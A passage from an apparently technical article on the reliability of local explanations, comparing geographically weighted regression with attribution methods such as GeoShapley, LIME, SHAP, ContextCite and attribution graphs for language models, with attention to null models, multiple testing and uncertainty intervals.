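The simulation suited GeoShapley in several ways. GeoShapley divides a prediction into a location effect, effects of single features, and effects of single features that vary by location, and the simulation's formula contains exactly these parts. The inputs were independent of each other and of location, so the simulation did not include the clustered and correlated inputs that caused the worst errors in GWR. The true slopes also changed smoothly, and noise made up only 2.5% of the variation in the outcome.

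Li and Peng (2025), in *Can Moran Eigenvectors Improve Machine Learning of Spatial Data?*, gave the same input both a curved effect and a slope that varied by place, which made one part of the test harder. They used a grid and a map of 3,109 US counties to compare models given plain coordinates with models given the map patterns used in spatial filtering. The models given plain coordinates predicted more accurately. But the inputs were again independent and had no spatial pattern, so the simulation could not show whether an explainer would mistake a curve for a spatial effect.

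That mistake is a real risk when researchers convert GeoShapley's output into slopes. The basic conversion is

slope = (effect of the feature + its interaction with location)/(feature value − average feature value)

On the x² road, where x runs from 0 to 10, x averages 5 and x² averages 33.3. At x = 5.5 the feature's effect is 30.25 − 33.3, or about −3.1. Dividing that by 0.5, the distance from the average x, gives a slope of −6.2, but the true slope there is 11. The formula works for straight lines, but for curves it can give the wrong sign near the average.

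The software can instead estimate the slopes by running GWR on the GeoShapley values. Li used this method to compare boosted trees with MGWR on the 2020 US presidential election, with seven inputs for 3,108 counties. The two models produced similar maps of the slopes for education, population density and the share of Black residents. However, GWR smoothed the GeoShapley values before the comparison, which makes the similarity weaker evidence. The share of residents with a degree also had an S-shaped effect in the boosted trees. Educated counties cluster together, so both methods could have turned a curve that is the same everywhere into slopes that vary by place, and the maps could agree because they share that error.

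An auditor can use GeoShapley to check whether a model's rule varies by place, because it separates a feature's general effect from its interaction with location before any smoothing. The auditor should examine that interaction rather than the combined slope. In the election model, the interaction was smaller than the general effect for every feature.

### An expert as the benchmark

Mohammadi and Aslansefat had no known truth for their three city models, so in Hull they asked a domain expert which inputs and areas mattered most for crime. The method's top ten of 30 inputs included seven of the expert's ten, compared with about three expected by chance. Of the 20 areas to which the model's predictions were most sensitive, 16 were among the 58 the expert highlighted, compared with about seven expected by chance.

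Across all 168 areas, the agreement was much weaker. Areas the expert had highlighted ranked above the others in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random ranking. The significance tests also treated the areas as interchangeable, although neighbouring areas tend to be alike.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the attributions were correct, because the expert was describing crime in Hull rather than the model's behaviour. Location is a particularly poor test because the Hull model predicted crime equally well without coordinates, with an R squared of 0.896 without them and 0.895 with them.

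The design alone can also create differences between areas. Geo-SMILE measures how the average prediction for the whole city changes when it moves one group of observations elsewhere. Suppose moving any house would change its predicted price by the same amount, 0.10 on the model's scale. A group containing 2% of the houses gets a coefficient of 0.002, and a group containing 0.5% gets 0.0005. Mohammadi and Aslansefat warn that group size can affect the coefficients in this way. They call for benchmarks in which researchers know how the model responds, which would be a better test than an expert's opinion of the city.

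### Training a model to have similar attributions

If scattered attributions are hard to trust, a developer could train a model to produce smoother ones. *SX-GeoTree* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this with a decision tree. An ordinary regression tree chooses each split to reduce prediction error. The SX-GeoTree model multiplies that reduction by two other scores. The first is higher when neighbouring places have less similar errors. The second is modularity, which measures how clearly a network divides into groups, here groups of places that are alike and have similar SHAP values. Places count as alike if they have similar inputs or, in another version, similar GWR coefficients.

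They tested the method on economic output in 83 counties of Fujian, China, and on 21,613 house sales in the Seattle area.

| Data and definition of alike | Modularity, ordinary tree | Modularity, SX-GeoTree | R squared on test data, ordinary tree | R squared on test data, SX-GeoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian, similar inputs | 0.079 | 0.192 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Fujian, similar GWR coefficients | 0.064 | 0.168 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
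| Seattle, similar inputs | 0.050 | 0.105 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Seattle, similar GWR coefficients | 0.042 | 0.077 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Modularity roughly doubled, while accuracy was slightly lower than an ordinary tree's. In Fujian, the accuracy gap was larger when the comparison was with a spatial tree without the extra objectives, which reached an R squared of 0.86.

Kang and colleagues regard the smoother attributions as more robust and trustworthy. Smoothness is not evidence that attributions are correct, though a lender might reasonably want similar applicants to receive similar reasons. A model that gives everybody the same score has perfectly smooth attributions, all equal to zero. If a model deducts 100 points when the debt ratio passes 40%, correct attributions for applicants at 39% and 41% should differ sharply, and an explainer that smoothed over the jump would misdescribe the model.

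SX-GeoTree avoids that fault because it changes the model, not the explainer, so SHAP values describe the new tree as accurately as they described the old one. But once a developer has trained a model to have similar attributions in similar places, their similarity is weak evidence about the world. In the version based on GWR, the training also favours agreement with GWR's coefficients, including any false heterogeneity in them. The Fujian sample is only about half the minimum size that Páez and colleagues recommended for GWR.

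### A null model for attributions

Harris and colleagues' spatial bootstrap measures how much local slopes would vary if the true effects were constant. An auditor could ask the equivalent question about a deployed model:

1. Decide what should stay constant if the suspicion is wrong, such as the effect of income in the two groups.
2. Fit a null model with that restriction to the deployed model's scores, using the same applicants and extra runs of the model where the applicants are too few or too alike.
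3. Run the same explainer on the null model, with the same settings and reference set.
4. Compare the spread of the attributions, or the gap between the groups, with the result for the deployed model.

For the logarithm of income, the result depends on which null model the auditor chooses.

| | Lender's model | Null model: one straight line | Null model: one curve for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
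| Average slope per £1,000, group A | 3.07 | 1.67 | 3.07 |
| Average slope per £1,000, group B | 1.44 | 1.67 | 1.44 |
| Average SHAP value, group A | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Average SHAP value, group B | +30 | +30 | +30 |

The straight line passes through the scores at £20,000 and £80,000, and the lender's slopes vary compared with it. The auditor can trace the single curve by running the model at other incomes, and one rule following that curve would produce exactly the gap between the groups. The SHAP values match under both null models, so the 60-point gap between their averages is no evidence of varying slopes or of different rules.

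The null model should therefore allow everything except the suspected difference. If income legitimately counts for more when an applicant has large debts, the null model should include that interaction. Otherwise, a difference in debts between the groups could look like a difference in the rule. The auditor also has to check that the null model fits the scores well, since a poor fit could create or conceal a gap.

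A deployed model's scores contain no noise, so this comparison needs no repeated simulation. If the question is about borrowers or the training process, the auditor needs the full bootstrap. The auditor would fit the null model to actual repayments, use it to simulate perhaps 99 new sets of repayments for the same borrowers, and retrain the lender's type of model on each set. Running the explainer on all 99 models would show how much variation in attributions training produces when the true effects are constant. As in the spatial version, the simulated errors should be correlated if the real ones are.

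Some variation in attributions will appear by chance. Suppose a model learns a separate income slope for each of two groups of 500 borrowers, and income and noise both have a variance of 1. If the true slopes are equal, the difference between the two learned slopes has a standard deviation of 0.063 and will exceed 0.12 about 5% of the time. A difference of 0.10 would therefore be weak evidence that the borrowers themselves differ, though the model would still be treating the two groups differently.

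Parts of this procedure are already established. Geographers have published and tested the bootstrap for local slopes, and researchers routinely test explainers on simulated data. Li's linear regression, for which GeoShapley showed only constant effects, comes close to a null check. But a linear regression without interactions cannot represent varying effects, so his result tests the explainer, not whether a flexible model finds variation in noise.

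The proposal to use the whole procedure in an attribution audit rests on an analogy, and the procedure's error rates need testing before a regulator relies on it. An auditor can begin by adding a known difference to the null model, such as making the income curve 20% flatter for group B. If the check misses that difference, then finding no difference in the lender's model is very weak evidence that none exists.

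## Standard errors and many tests at once

GWR software reports a standard error with every local coefficient, and analysts use it to decide which parts of a map to believe. Some attribution methods now report intervals too. In both fields, the interval accounts for only some sources of error, and anyone who checks hundreds of them will find some that look convincing by chance.

### The standard error of a local coefficient

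For a fixed bandwidth, each local coefficient is a weighted sum of the observed outcomes:

b = c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + cₙyₙ

For the three house sales used earlier to illustrate the GWR formula, the slope of £23,200 per bedroom is −0.66 times the first price, plus 0.32 times the second, plus 0.34 times the third. If the errors are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is

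σ · √(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)

The square root here is 0.81, so if σ is £50,000 the standard error is about £40,300. Dividing the slope by its standard error gives a t-value of 0.57. Analysts usually call a slope significantly different from zero only if its t-value is above about 2 or below about −2, so these sales provide almost no evidence that bedrooms raise prices.

The analyst has to estimate σ from the model's errors, allowing for how flexible the model is. In *Some Notes on Parametric Significance Tests for Geographically Weighted Regression*, Brunsdon, Fotheringham and Charlton (1999) fitted a local constant and a local slope for floor area to 82 house sales around Deal, in Kent, with a bandwidth of 400 metres. GWR left 32.6 degrees of freedom for estimating σ, compared with 80 for an ordinary regression.

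The standard error treats the bandwidth as fixed, although the analyst has usually chosen it by searching the same data. It also assumes independent errors. In the earlier example of two streets with shared errors, this gave a standard error of £22,400 instead of the correct £52,400. It also assumes that the relationship inside the window is a straight line with one slope. When the value of a bedroom fell with distance, a 4 km window had a standard error of £1,770 but a bias of £5,330. A 95% interval from that window would contain the true slope about 15% of the time.

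Standard errors are harder to calculate for MGWR because it estimates each slope from what the others leave unexplained. Yu, Fotheringham and colleagues (2020) derived the first ones in *Inference in Multiscale Geographically Weighted Regression*. One shortcut is to treat the other slopes as known. *A Top-Down Scale Approach for Multiscale Geographically and Temporally Weighted Regression* compares this shortcut with the full method on 2,667 observations of beet yellows, a virus disease of sugar beet. The full method's standard errors were 1.4 to 4.8 times as large as the shortcut's, depending on the coefficient. The table gives the share of local slopes that were significant at the 1% level.

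| Input | Shortcut | Full method | Full method, corrected for many tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grassland within 5 km | 65.0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Rain in the previous month | 42.4% | 26.0% | 15.5% |
| Seed treatment | 94.2% | 35.6% | 31.8% |
| Distance to the nearest seed-production field | 96.9% | 92.5% | 92.3% |

An analyst using the shortcut would have reported that grassland mattered for most observations. Nobody knows the true slopes for these data, so the comparison cannot show how many of the remaining results are false. The full method also does not account for the search for bandwidths and inputs, and it assumes independent errors.

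### Twenty-five false positives

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time when the true slope is zero. If an input has no effect anywhere and the analyst tests its slope at 500 places, the expected number of false positives is 25.

False positives will rarely be scattered evenly over the map. Neighbouring windows share most of their observations, so an unusual group of house prices affects all the slopes around it. As an extreme case, suppose the 500 places form ten districts of 50, and every place in a district uses the same data. The expected number of false positives is still 25, but 60% of such maps will contain none, and the rest will contain at least one district where all 50 slopes are false positives. An analyst who sees 50 significant slopes side by side is likely to look for a local explanation.

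The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0001 and requires a t-value of about 3.89. It keeps the chance of any false positive on the map below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. But the example contains only ten different tests, so a level of 0.005 and a t-value of 2.81 would be enough. If a district has a real effect three times as large as its standard error, the analyst detects it 58% of the time with a threshold of 2.81 and 19% with a threshold of 3.89.

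### The effective number of tests

da Silva and Fotheringham (2016), in *The Multiple Testing Issue in Geographically Weighted Regression*, proposed a correction that allows for the overlap between windows. As Oshan and colleagues give it, the level for each test is

α = ξ / (ENP/p)

where ξ is the acceptable chance of any false positive, usually 0.05. ENP is the effective number of parameters, the quantity tr(S) that AICc uses to penalise flexibility, and p is the number of parameters in the corresponding ordinary regression. Oshan and colleagues describe p as the number of explanatory variables, but it has to include the constant. Otherwise α would not equal ξ when GWR reduces to an ordinary regression, as they say it should.

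In the example of ten districts, GWR amounts to ten separate regressions, so ENP is 10p and the formula gives exactly the right level, 0.05/10 = 0.005. With ordinary overlapping windows, the ratio is an approximation. Suppose a model for 500 places has a constant and two inputs, and its ENP is 60. The ratio is 60/3 = 20, so the level is 0.05/20 = 0.0025 and the required t-value is about 3.0.

Any false positives that remain will still cluster. At a significance level of 0.0025, 500 tests produce 1.25 false positives on average. If only one map in twenty contains any, those maps will contain an average of 25 each.

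Da Silva and Fotheringham compared their correction with Bonferroni and an earlier proposal based on the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. They judged theirs the best of the three and concluded that GWR generally needs some correction.

In MGWR each coefficient has its own bandwidth, so the effective number of tests differs between coefficients. Yu and colleagues showed how to split the effective number of parameters into a part for each coefficient, ENPⱼ. The significance level for coefficient j is then ξ/ENPⱼ. Oshan and colleagues illustrate this with the prices of 2,203 Airbnb rentals in the Prenzlauer Berg district of Berlin.

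| Coefficient | Bandwidth, in neighbours | ENPⱼ | Level for each test | Required t-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local constant | 191 | 31.9 | 0.0016 | 3.17 |
| Review score | 1,279 | 4.8 | 0.0105 | 2.56 |
| Number of guests | 79 | 73.8 | 0.0007 | 3.40 |
| Bathrooms | 2,200 | 1.4 | 0.0356 | 2.10 |

The slope for bathrooms hardly varies across the district, so testing it 2,203 times is almost the same as testing it once. Bonferroni would require a t-value of about 4.2 for all four coefficients. However, the correction applies to each map separately. If the four maps were independent and no effect existed, the chance of a false positive on at least one map would be about 19%.

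A stricter threshold does not correct a standard error that is too small. If shared errors made the true standard error 2.3 times the reported one, as on the two streets, a threshold of 3.0 would be equivalent to one of about 1.3, and each test would give a false positive roughly 20% of the time instead of 0.25%.

Local tests also compare each slope with zero, not with the slopes elsewhere. Suppose a bedroom adds £20,000 everywhere, but the standard error is £5,000 in a city with many sales and £12,000 in the countryside. The typical t-values are 4.0 and 1.7, so a map that hides insignificant slopes will show an effect only in the city. Testing whether the slope varies requires the heterogeneity tests described earlier.

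### What can vary in an attribution

LIME's coefficients vary between runs because it perturbs copies of the input at random. Kernel SHAP's values usually vary too, because it samples feature subsets. Querying the model more times reduces this sampling error.

More queries do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the method's settings, such as kernel width, bins or reference set. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures how attributions change when numerical features are sorted into bins. With three bins of equal width, SHAP values changed by a median of about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. With five or more bins, LIME's coefficients changed no more than they did between repeated runs, so comparing two single runs could not have revealed the effect of the bins.

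An auditor also cannot learn from more queries how much the attributions depend on which model the developer happened to train. To measure that, the auditor has to retrain the model or make assumptions about how it might have differed.

### Intervals for attributions

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, introduced Bayesian versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP (BayesLIME and BayesSHAP). Both methods treat the gap between the model's output and the surrogate's prediction as random noise, and calculate a range of plausible values for each coefficient given the copies drawn so far. For one defendant in COMPAS, a criminal justice data set, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped too much to show which feature mattered most. With 2,000 copies, the feature for being female clearly ranked first.

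These intervals cover sampling error only. They also let the auditor estimate how many more copies are needed after a pilot run:

extra copies = 4s² / [π̄ · (W/z)²] − S

S is the number of copies in the pilot, s² is the surrogate's weighted mean squared error, π̄ is the average weight of a copy, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. W is the distance from the centre of the interval to either end, although Slack and colleagues call it the width. With 200 pilot copies, a mean squared error of 0.01, an average weight of 0.5 and W = 0.02, the auditor needs about 570 more copies. Halving W raises this to about 2,900.

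BayLIME, a method from Zhao and colleagues, averages LIME's coefficients with a prior estimate. It also gives narrower intervals, but partly because the prior counts, in the simplest case, as extra copies. If the prior weighs as much as 900 copies and the auditor draws copies with a total weight of 100, the interval is about a third as wide as it would be without the prior, even if the prior is wrong.

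*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents tests of whether the top-ranked features would keep their places with unlimited sampling. In 60 experimental settings, the rate of false verifications never exceeded the chosen level. At the 5% level on German credit data, the tests could not verify even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the 30 applicants. These tests, too, cover only sampling error.

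Several methods from 2026 deal with other sources of uncertainty. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a SHAP value could change if the training data had contained a few more cases of unknown outcome. Suppose 10 of the 30 borrowers in one leaf of a decision tree defaulted, so the leaf predicts 0.33. One more borrower would change the prediction to between 0.32 (10/31) and 0.35 (11/31). In a leaf with one default among three borrowers, the range would be 0.25 to 0.50. In its pessimistic version, the method finds the placement of the extra cases that moves each attribution furthest.

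The result covers only part of the uncertainty about the trained model because Zhu and colleagues keep the tree's splits fixed. Their interval does not account for the possibility that a retrained tree would split on bank statements instead of the income stated on the application form.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) provides confidence intervals for the average size of a feature's SHAP values in a population. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides them for a feature's contribution to predictive accuracy, using conditional replacement. Both intervals account for the uncertainty in estimating the true relationship from a limited sample. They would help a researcher learn what predicts default among borrowers, but they don't describe why a lender's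 model refused a particular person.

Conformal methods use held-out cases to set the width of an interval so that a chosen share of new cases falls inside it. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) produces such intervals for types of input data, and describes earlier work that did so for single features. The guarantee in that earlier work holds on average over cases. If 95% of intervals are correct, 500 out of 10,000 will be wrong, and those could all belong to the unusual applicants who interest an auditor most.

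None of these intervals covers the choice of settings, so the auditor still needs to report a range of widths or reference sets.

### Scanning thousands of cases

Suppose an auditor runs LIME on 5,000 refused applicants to find any whom the model penalised for their postcode. The model does not use postcode, but because LIME fits each explanation to a limited number of perturbed copies of the applicant, each postcode coefficient has a standard error of 0.01. At the 5% level, about 250 applicants will appear to have a significant postcode effect. The largest coefficient will be at least about 0.037 in absolute value, which would look alarming in a report that showed only that applicant.

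If the auditor draws separate copies for each applicant, the sampling errors are independent, unlike those of neighbouring places in GWR, so the Bonferroni correction is hardly too strict. It sets the significance level at 0.00001, so a coefficient must be 4.4 standard errors from zero. The auditor can compensate by drawing about five times as many copies, enough to bring a coefficient that just passed the uncorrected test up to the new threshold. Reusing one set of copies for all applicants would save queries, but the false positives would then tend to occur together.

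The auditor has to correct for every result they looked at. Searching 20 features for each applicant makes 100,000 tests, and trying three kernel widths makes 300,000. The auditor should therefore choose the model version, cases, features, groups, explainer, settings and reference set beforehand. Goldwasser and Hooker's test of whether a set of features ranks at the top also requires choosing the set's size in advance.

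The auditor also needs a rule for choosing the number of copies. Goldwasser and Hooker warn that sampling until a result becomes significant raises the rate of false positives. Checking five times at equal intervals, and stopping at the first significant result, raises it from 5% to about 14%. They offer a test that stays valid however often the auditor checks, and a method that discards the old samples after each failed attempt.

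An auditor can often save work by using the scan only to choose cases for a second look. The auditor can retest the 250 flagged applicants with fresh copies and correct for 250 tests instead of 5,000. Reusing the original copies would not work, because the auditor selected these applicants for having unusually large errors. Better still, the auditor can change each applicant's postcode and rerun the model, which in this example would leave every score unchanged.

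The auditor also has to decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter, because with enough copies almost any coefficient that is not exactly zero becomes significant. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* reports that nearly all its tests remained significant after correction, and notes that significance is easy to reach with 120 paired cases. Brunsdon and colleagues similarly warned geographers in 1999 that a significant effect need not be an interesting one. It is more useful for the auditor to test whether the postcode changes the score by more than, say, 0.02 than whether it changes the score at all.

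If the question is about borrowers or the training process, the tests overlap again, because similar applicants' attributions depend on many of the same training cases. Extra copies do not help, but the auditor can run the whole scan on each of the 99 simulated null models from the previous section and record the largest attribution from each. If the largest attribution in the lender's model exceeds at least 95 of those 99 maxima, it is significant at the 5% level, and the auditor does not need to count the effective number of tests.

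### Narrow intervals around wrong answers

Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of copies grows, the uncertainty about the surrogate's coefficients shrinks to zero, while the surrogate's estimated error approaches the error of fitting a straight line to the model.

In the earlier cubic example, f(x) = x³ − 3x at x = 0, copies with a standard deviation of 1.5 gave a slope of 3.75, but the gradient is −3. If the auditor draws 10,000 copies, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from about 3.64 to 3.86. The interval is narrow, but every value in it has the wrong sign for a small change in x.

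The interval is also too narrow as a measure of sampling error. The usual formula treats the surrogate's errors as noise of the same size everywhere, but here they come from the model's curvature and are largest for the copies furthest from the case, which have the most influence on the slope. Repeated runs would vary about 2.6 times as much as the formula implies, so the correct interval is roughly 3.46 to 4.04. An auditor can measure this variation by repeating the run with fresh copies and recording the spread of the slopes. The spread would still not show that the model's output falls when x rises slightly from zero. The surrogate's R squared of 0.32 would be a warning, and running the model at x = 0.1, where the output is −0.299, would confirm the fall.

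## Attributions for language models

Every model discussed so far takes a fixed list of inputs, such as income and debt. A language model takes a text of any length and produces another text, so an auditor first has to decide what counts as an input and as the output. Some attribution methods remove parts of the prompt and measure how the probability of the response changes. Others trace contributions through the model's internal features. Both give local attributions, and both have problems when a prompt repeats information.

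### Removing parts of the prompt

Suppose a borrower asks a lender's chatbot what it costs to repay a loan early. Search software adds several of the lender's documents to the prompt, and the chatbot answers that the fee is £200. An auditor wants to know which sentences led to that answer.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, propose the following method:

1. Split the documents into sources, usually single sentences.
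2. Make copies of the prompt, and toss a coin for every source in each copy to decide whether to keep it.
3. For each copy, compute the probability P that the model would give its original response.
4. Convert P to its logit, ln(P/(1 − P)), which has no upper or lower limit.
5. Use the lasso to fit a linear surrogate to the logits, with a one for each source that a copy keeps and a zero for each source that it drops. The coefficients are the attributions.

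This method resembles LIME's regression but gives every copy the same weight. The lasso sets most coefficients to zero, which is reasonable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also lets the method work with few copies. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 copies were enough for 98 sentences, although ordinary least squares would have had no unique solution.

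The attributions are local because they describe one response to one prompt. The same documents would get different coefficients for a different question. But the copies are far from the original prompt. If a prompt has 98 sentences and a fair coin decides whether to keep each one, a copy loses 49 on average, and almost every copy loses between 34 and 64. The surrogate is therefore fitted to prompts with about half their sentences missing and has to extrapolate to the full prompt.

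Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two language models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the response fell. They also checked whether the coefficients could rank random removals by their effect. With 32 copies, ContextCite did at least as well as leave-one-out, which removes one source at a time, and methods based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. This is good evidence that the coefficients predict what happens when sentences are removed at random, but weaker evidence about small changes to the full prompt.

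The method also scores the exact wording of the response. If removing a sentence made the chatbot say "You would pay £200" instead of "The fee is £200", the probability of the original response would fall even though the answer was the same.

### Two passages with the same answer

Suppose two passages in the prompt each state the fee, and each copy of the prompt keeps each passage independently with probability p. For simplicity, let the output be 1 if the copy keeps at least one of the two passages and 0 otherwise.

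A passage's coefficient is then the average output for copies that include it minus the average output for copies that don't. The output is always 1 when the passage is present. When it is absent, the output is 1 only if the other passage is present, which happens with probability p, so the coefficient is 1 − p.

In the opposite case, the model needs both passages, perhaps because one gives the fee as 2% of the balance and the other gives the balance as £10,000. Each coefficient is then p.

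| | Either passage is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of each passage, p = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Coefficient of each passage, p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coefficient of each passage, p = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Effect of removing one passage alone | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |

ContextCite keeps each passage with probability p = 0.5. At that value, the coefficients and the R squared of 0.67 are the same whether either passage is enough or both are needed, so an auditor can't tell from a coefficient of 0.5 whether deleting one passage would change the answer. The auditor could find out by comparing the coefficients at two values of p. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as an approximation to leave-one-out, but when either passage is enough, the two methods agree only if p is close to 1.

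The example combines the problems of collinearity and bandwidth. The passages carry the same information, much as bedrooms and bathrooms do in a house-price regression, so neither has a clear effect of its own. The keep rate p acts as a bandwidth because it determines how far the copies are from the original prompt, and the coefficients change with p.

The usual collinearity checks would not detect this, however, because the coin tosses are independent and the ones and zeros therefore have a VIF of 1. The error also differs from the one in GWR, where collinearity leaves the sum of two slopes fairly well determined but makes the split uncertain. Here the equal split is right, but the sum is 2(1 − p), which is 1 at a keep rate of p = 0.5 and 0.2 at p = 0.9. If the auditor treats the two passages as a single source, that source's coefficient is 1 at every keep rate.

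A high keep rate also requires many more copies. At p = 0.9, a copy drops both passages only 1% of the time. In about 72% of runs with 32 copies, no copy would drop both, and the surrogate would then give each passage a coefficient of zero. Two auditors using different random seeds could easily disagree about whether the passages mattered.

Adding more passages with the same answer shrinks the coefficients further. With n such passages, each coefficient is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so five passages at p = 0.5 would get 0.06 each, and the lasso might reduce that to zero. This is realistic because documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out.

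Shapley's rule doesn't require choosing p. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of three AI agents that all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out gives each agent zero, while Shapley's rule gives each a third of the points. But Shapley's rule also gives the two passages 0.5 each in both columns of the table, so it has the same ambiguity as ContextCite.

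### Tracing contributions inside the model

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, attention moves information between words, and a component called an MLP transforms the information at each word. An attribution graph describes how these steps led to one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. Train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas.
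2. Run the model on one prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and record how active each feature is.
3. Substitute the features for the MLPs, hold the attention patterns at their values for this prompt, and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the original output.
4. Multiply each feature's activation by the weight that links it to each later feature. The product is its direct contribution.
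5. Remove the parts with little influence on the output, which usually leaves about a tenth of the features and error terms.

An attribution graph, like SHAP, shows contributions rather than slopes. For example, if a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 on a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the slope is 0.6, but the graph shows a contribution of 1.2, the activation times the weight.

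The graph is local because its weights depend on the attention patterns for this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call it only "locally valid" and compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away. The auditor doesn't have to choose a bandwidth, but can't tell from the graph how much the prompt could change before the graph stopped applying.

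Building an attribution graph requires access to the model's weights, whereas ContextCite requires only the probabilities the model assigns to responses. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that builds these graphs for popular models with public weights.

### Error terms and missing attention

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of error terms. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error terms, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of all influence on the output that originates from words in the prompt rather than from error terms.

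The replacement score is usually lower than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If 10% of the input at each step comes from error terms, only 66% of the influence is free of them after four steps. A representative graph from Ameisen and colleagues had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues published newer figures in *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026). They trained transcoders on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base and averaged the scores over 100 prompts. Their own method fixes the total number of active features per word but lets the number in each layer vary.

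| Transcoder | Active features per word | Variance left unexplained | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Number varies by layer | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

Even in the best case, 38% of the influence starts at error terms. The replacement score also depends on more than accuracy. The earlier method reproduced the MLPs least accurately but had the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features.

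They also used only prompts for which the model predicted the next word correctly, but auditors often need to explain mistakes or unusual behaviour. Graphs can be much less complete in such cases. When Ameisen and colleagues studied why a model refused a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error terms, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

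Neither score measures what the graph omits by holding attention fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to features for the letter B but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found that this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

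### Do the attributions predict interventions?

An auditor can test a graph by changing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influence shown in the graphs. In a broader test, they made the same changes to the original model and the local replacement model. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers, so the graphs are more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

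Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran a harder test with 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B. They grouped features by concept, suppressed the groups for one US state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% when they used random features. When they chose the features with the most influence in the graph, up to the same total influence, the rate was only 4.2%, so high influence was a poor guide to which features would produce a particular new answer.

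The 72.8% success rate is optimistic because Birardi and Paulo took the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair and, where needed, searched for a better strength. With all the groups and a standard strength, the success rate was 31.4%, compared with 4.6% for random features. At those settings, the original capital disappeared from the output in 92.8% of cases, but it also disappeared in 83.4% of cases with random features. An auditor therefore learns very little from seeing an answer disappear when a feature is disabled, unless there is a random control.

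Interventions on the prompt can also contradict an attribution. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact, such as a date, with a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages and ran the model again. The model had used the passages if it reported the false date, and had relied on memory if it repeated the original. They then tested whether attribution methods could tell these cases apart, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Leave-one-out scored only between 0.541 and 0.667 on six models.

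ContextCite also relies on deletion, and Abbas and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind separate the two cases only weakly. That is compatible with ContextCite's success in its own tests, because deleting a fact is different from replacing it. A model may have memorized a date that also appears in the prompt. The auditor can't delete the memorized copy, so the passage gets a coefficient near zero at every keep rate, even if the model would have answered with a false date had the passage contained one.

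Qwen2.5-7B was also more likely to answer from memory when the replacement date was further from the one it had memorized. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 4.6% of its answers came from memory. The share rose to 8.2% for 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. A real intervention therefore has something like a bandwidth too, and an auditor should report how large the change was.

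### Paraphrases, settings and seeds

Some of the best evidence on stability concerns circuits, sets of internal connections that account for a model's behaviour over a whole data set. This evidence applies only indirectly to a graph for one prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for circuits in three small language models on three simple tasks. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

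The average index was 0.56 when Méloux and colleagues resampled the data and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72 connections in the first case and 89 in the second. Changes to the method could reduce the overlap further. On one task, changing two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, although their error rates were similar (0.20 and 0.19). They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index under resampling is above 0.8.

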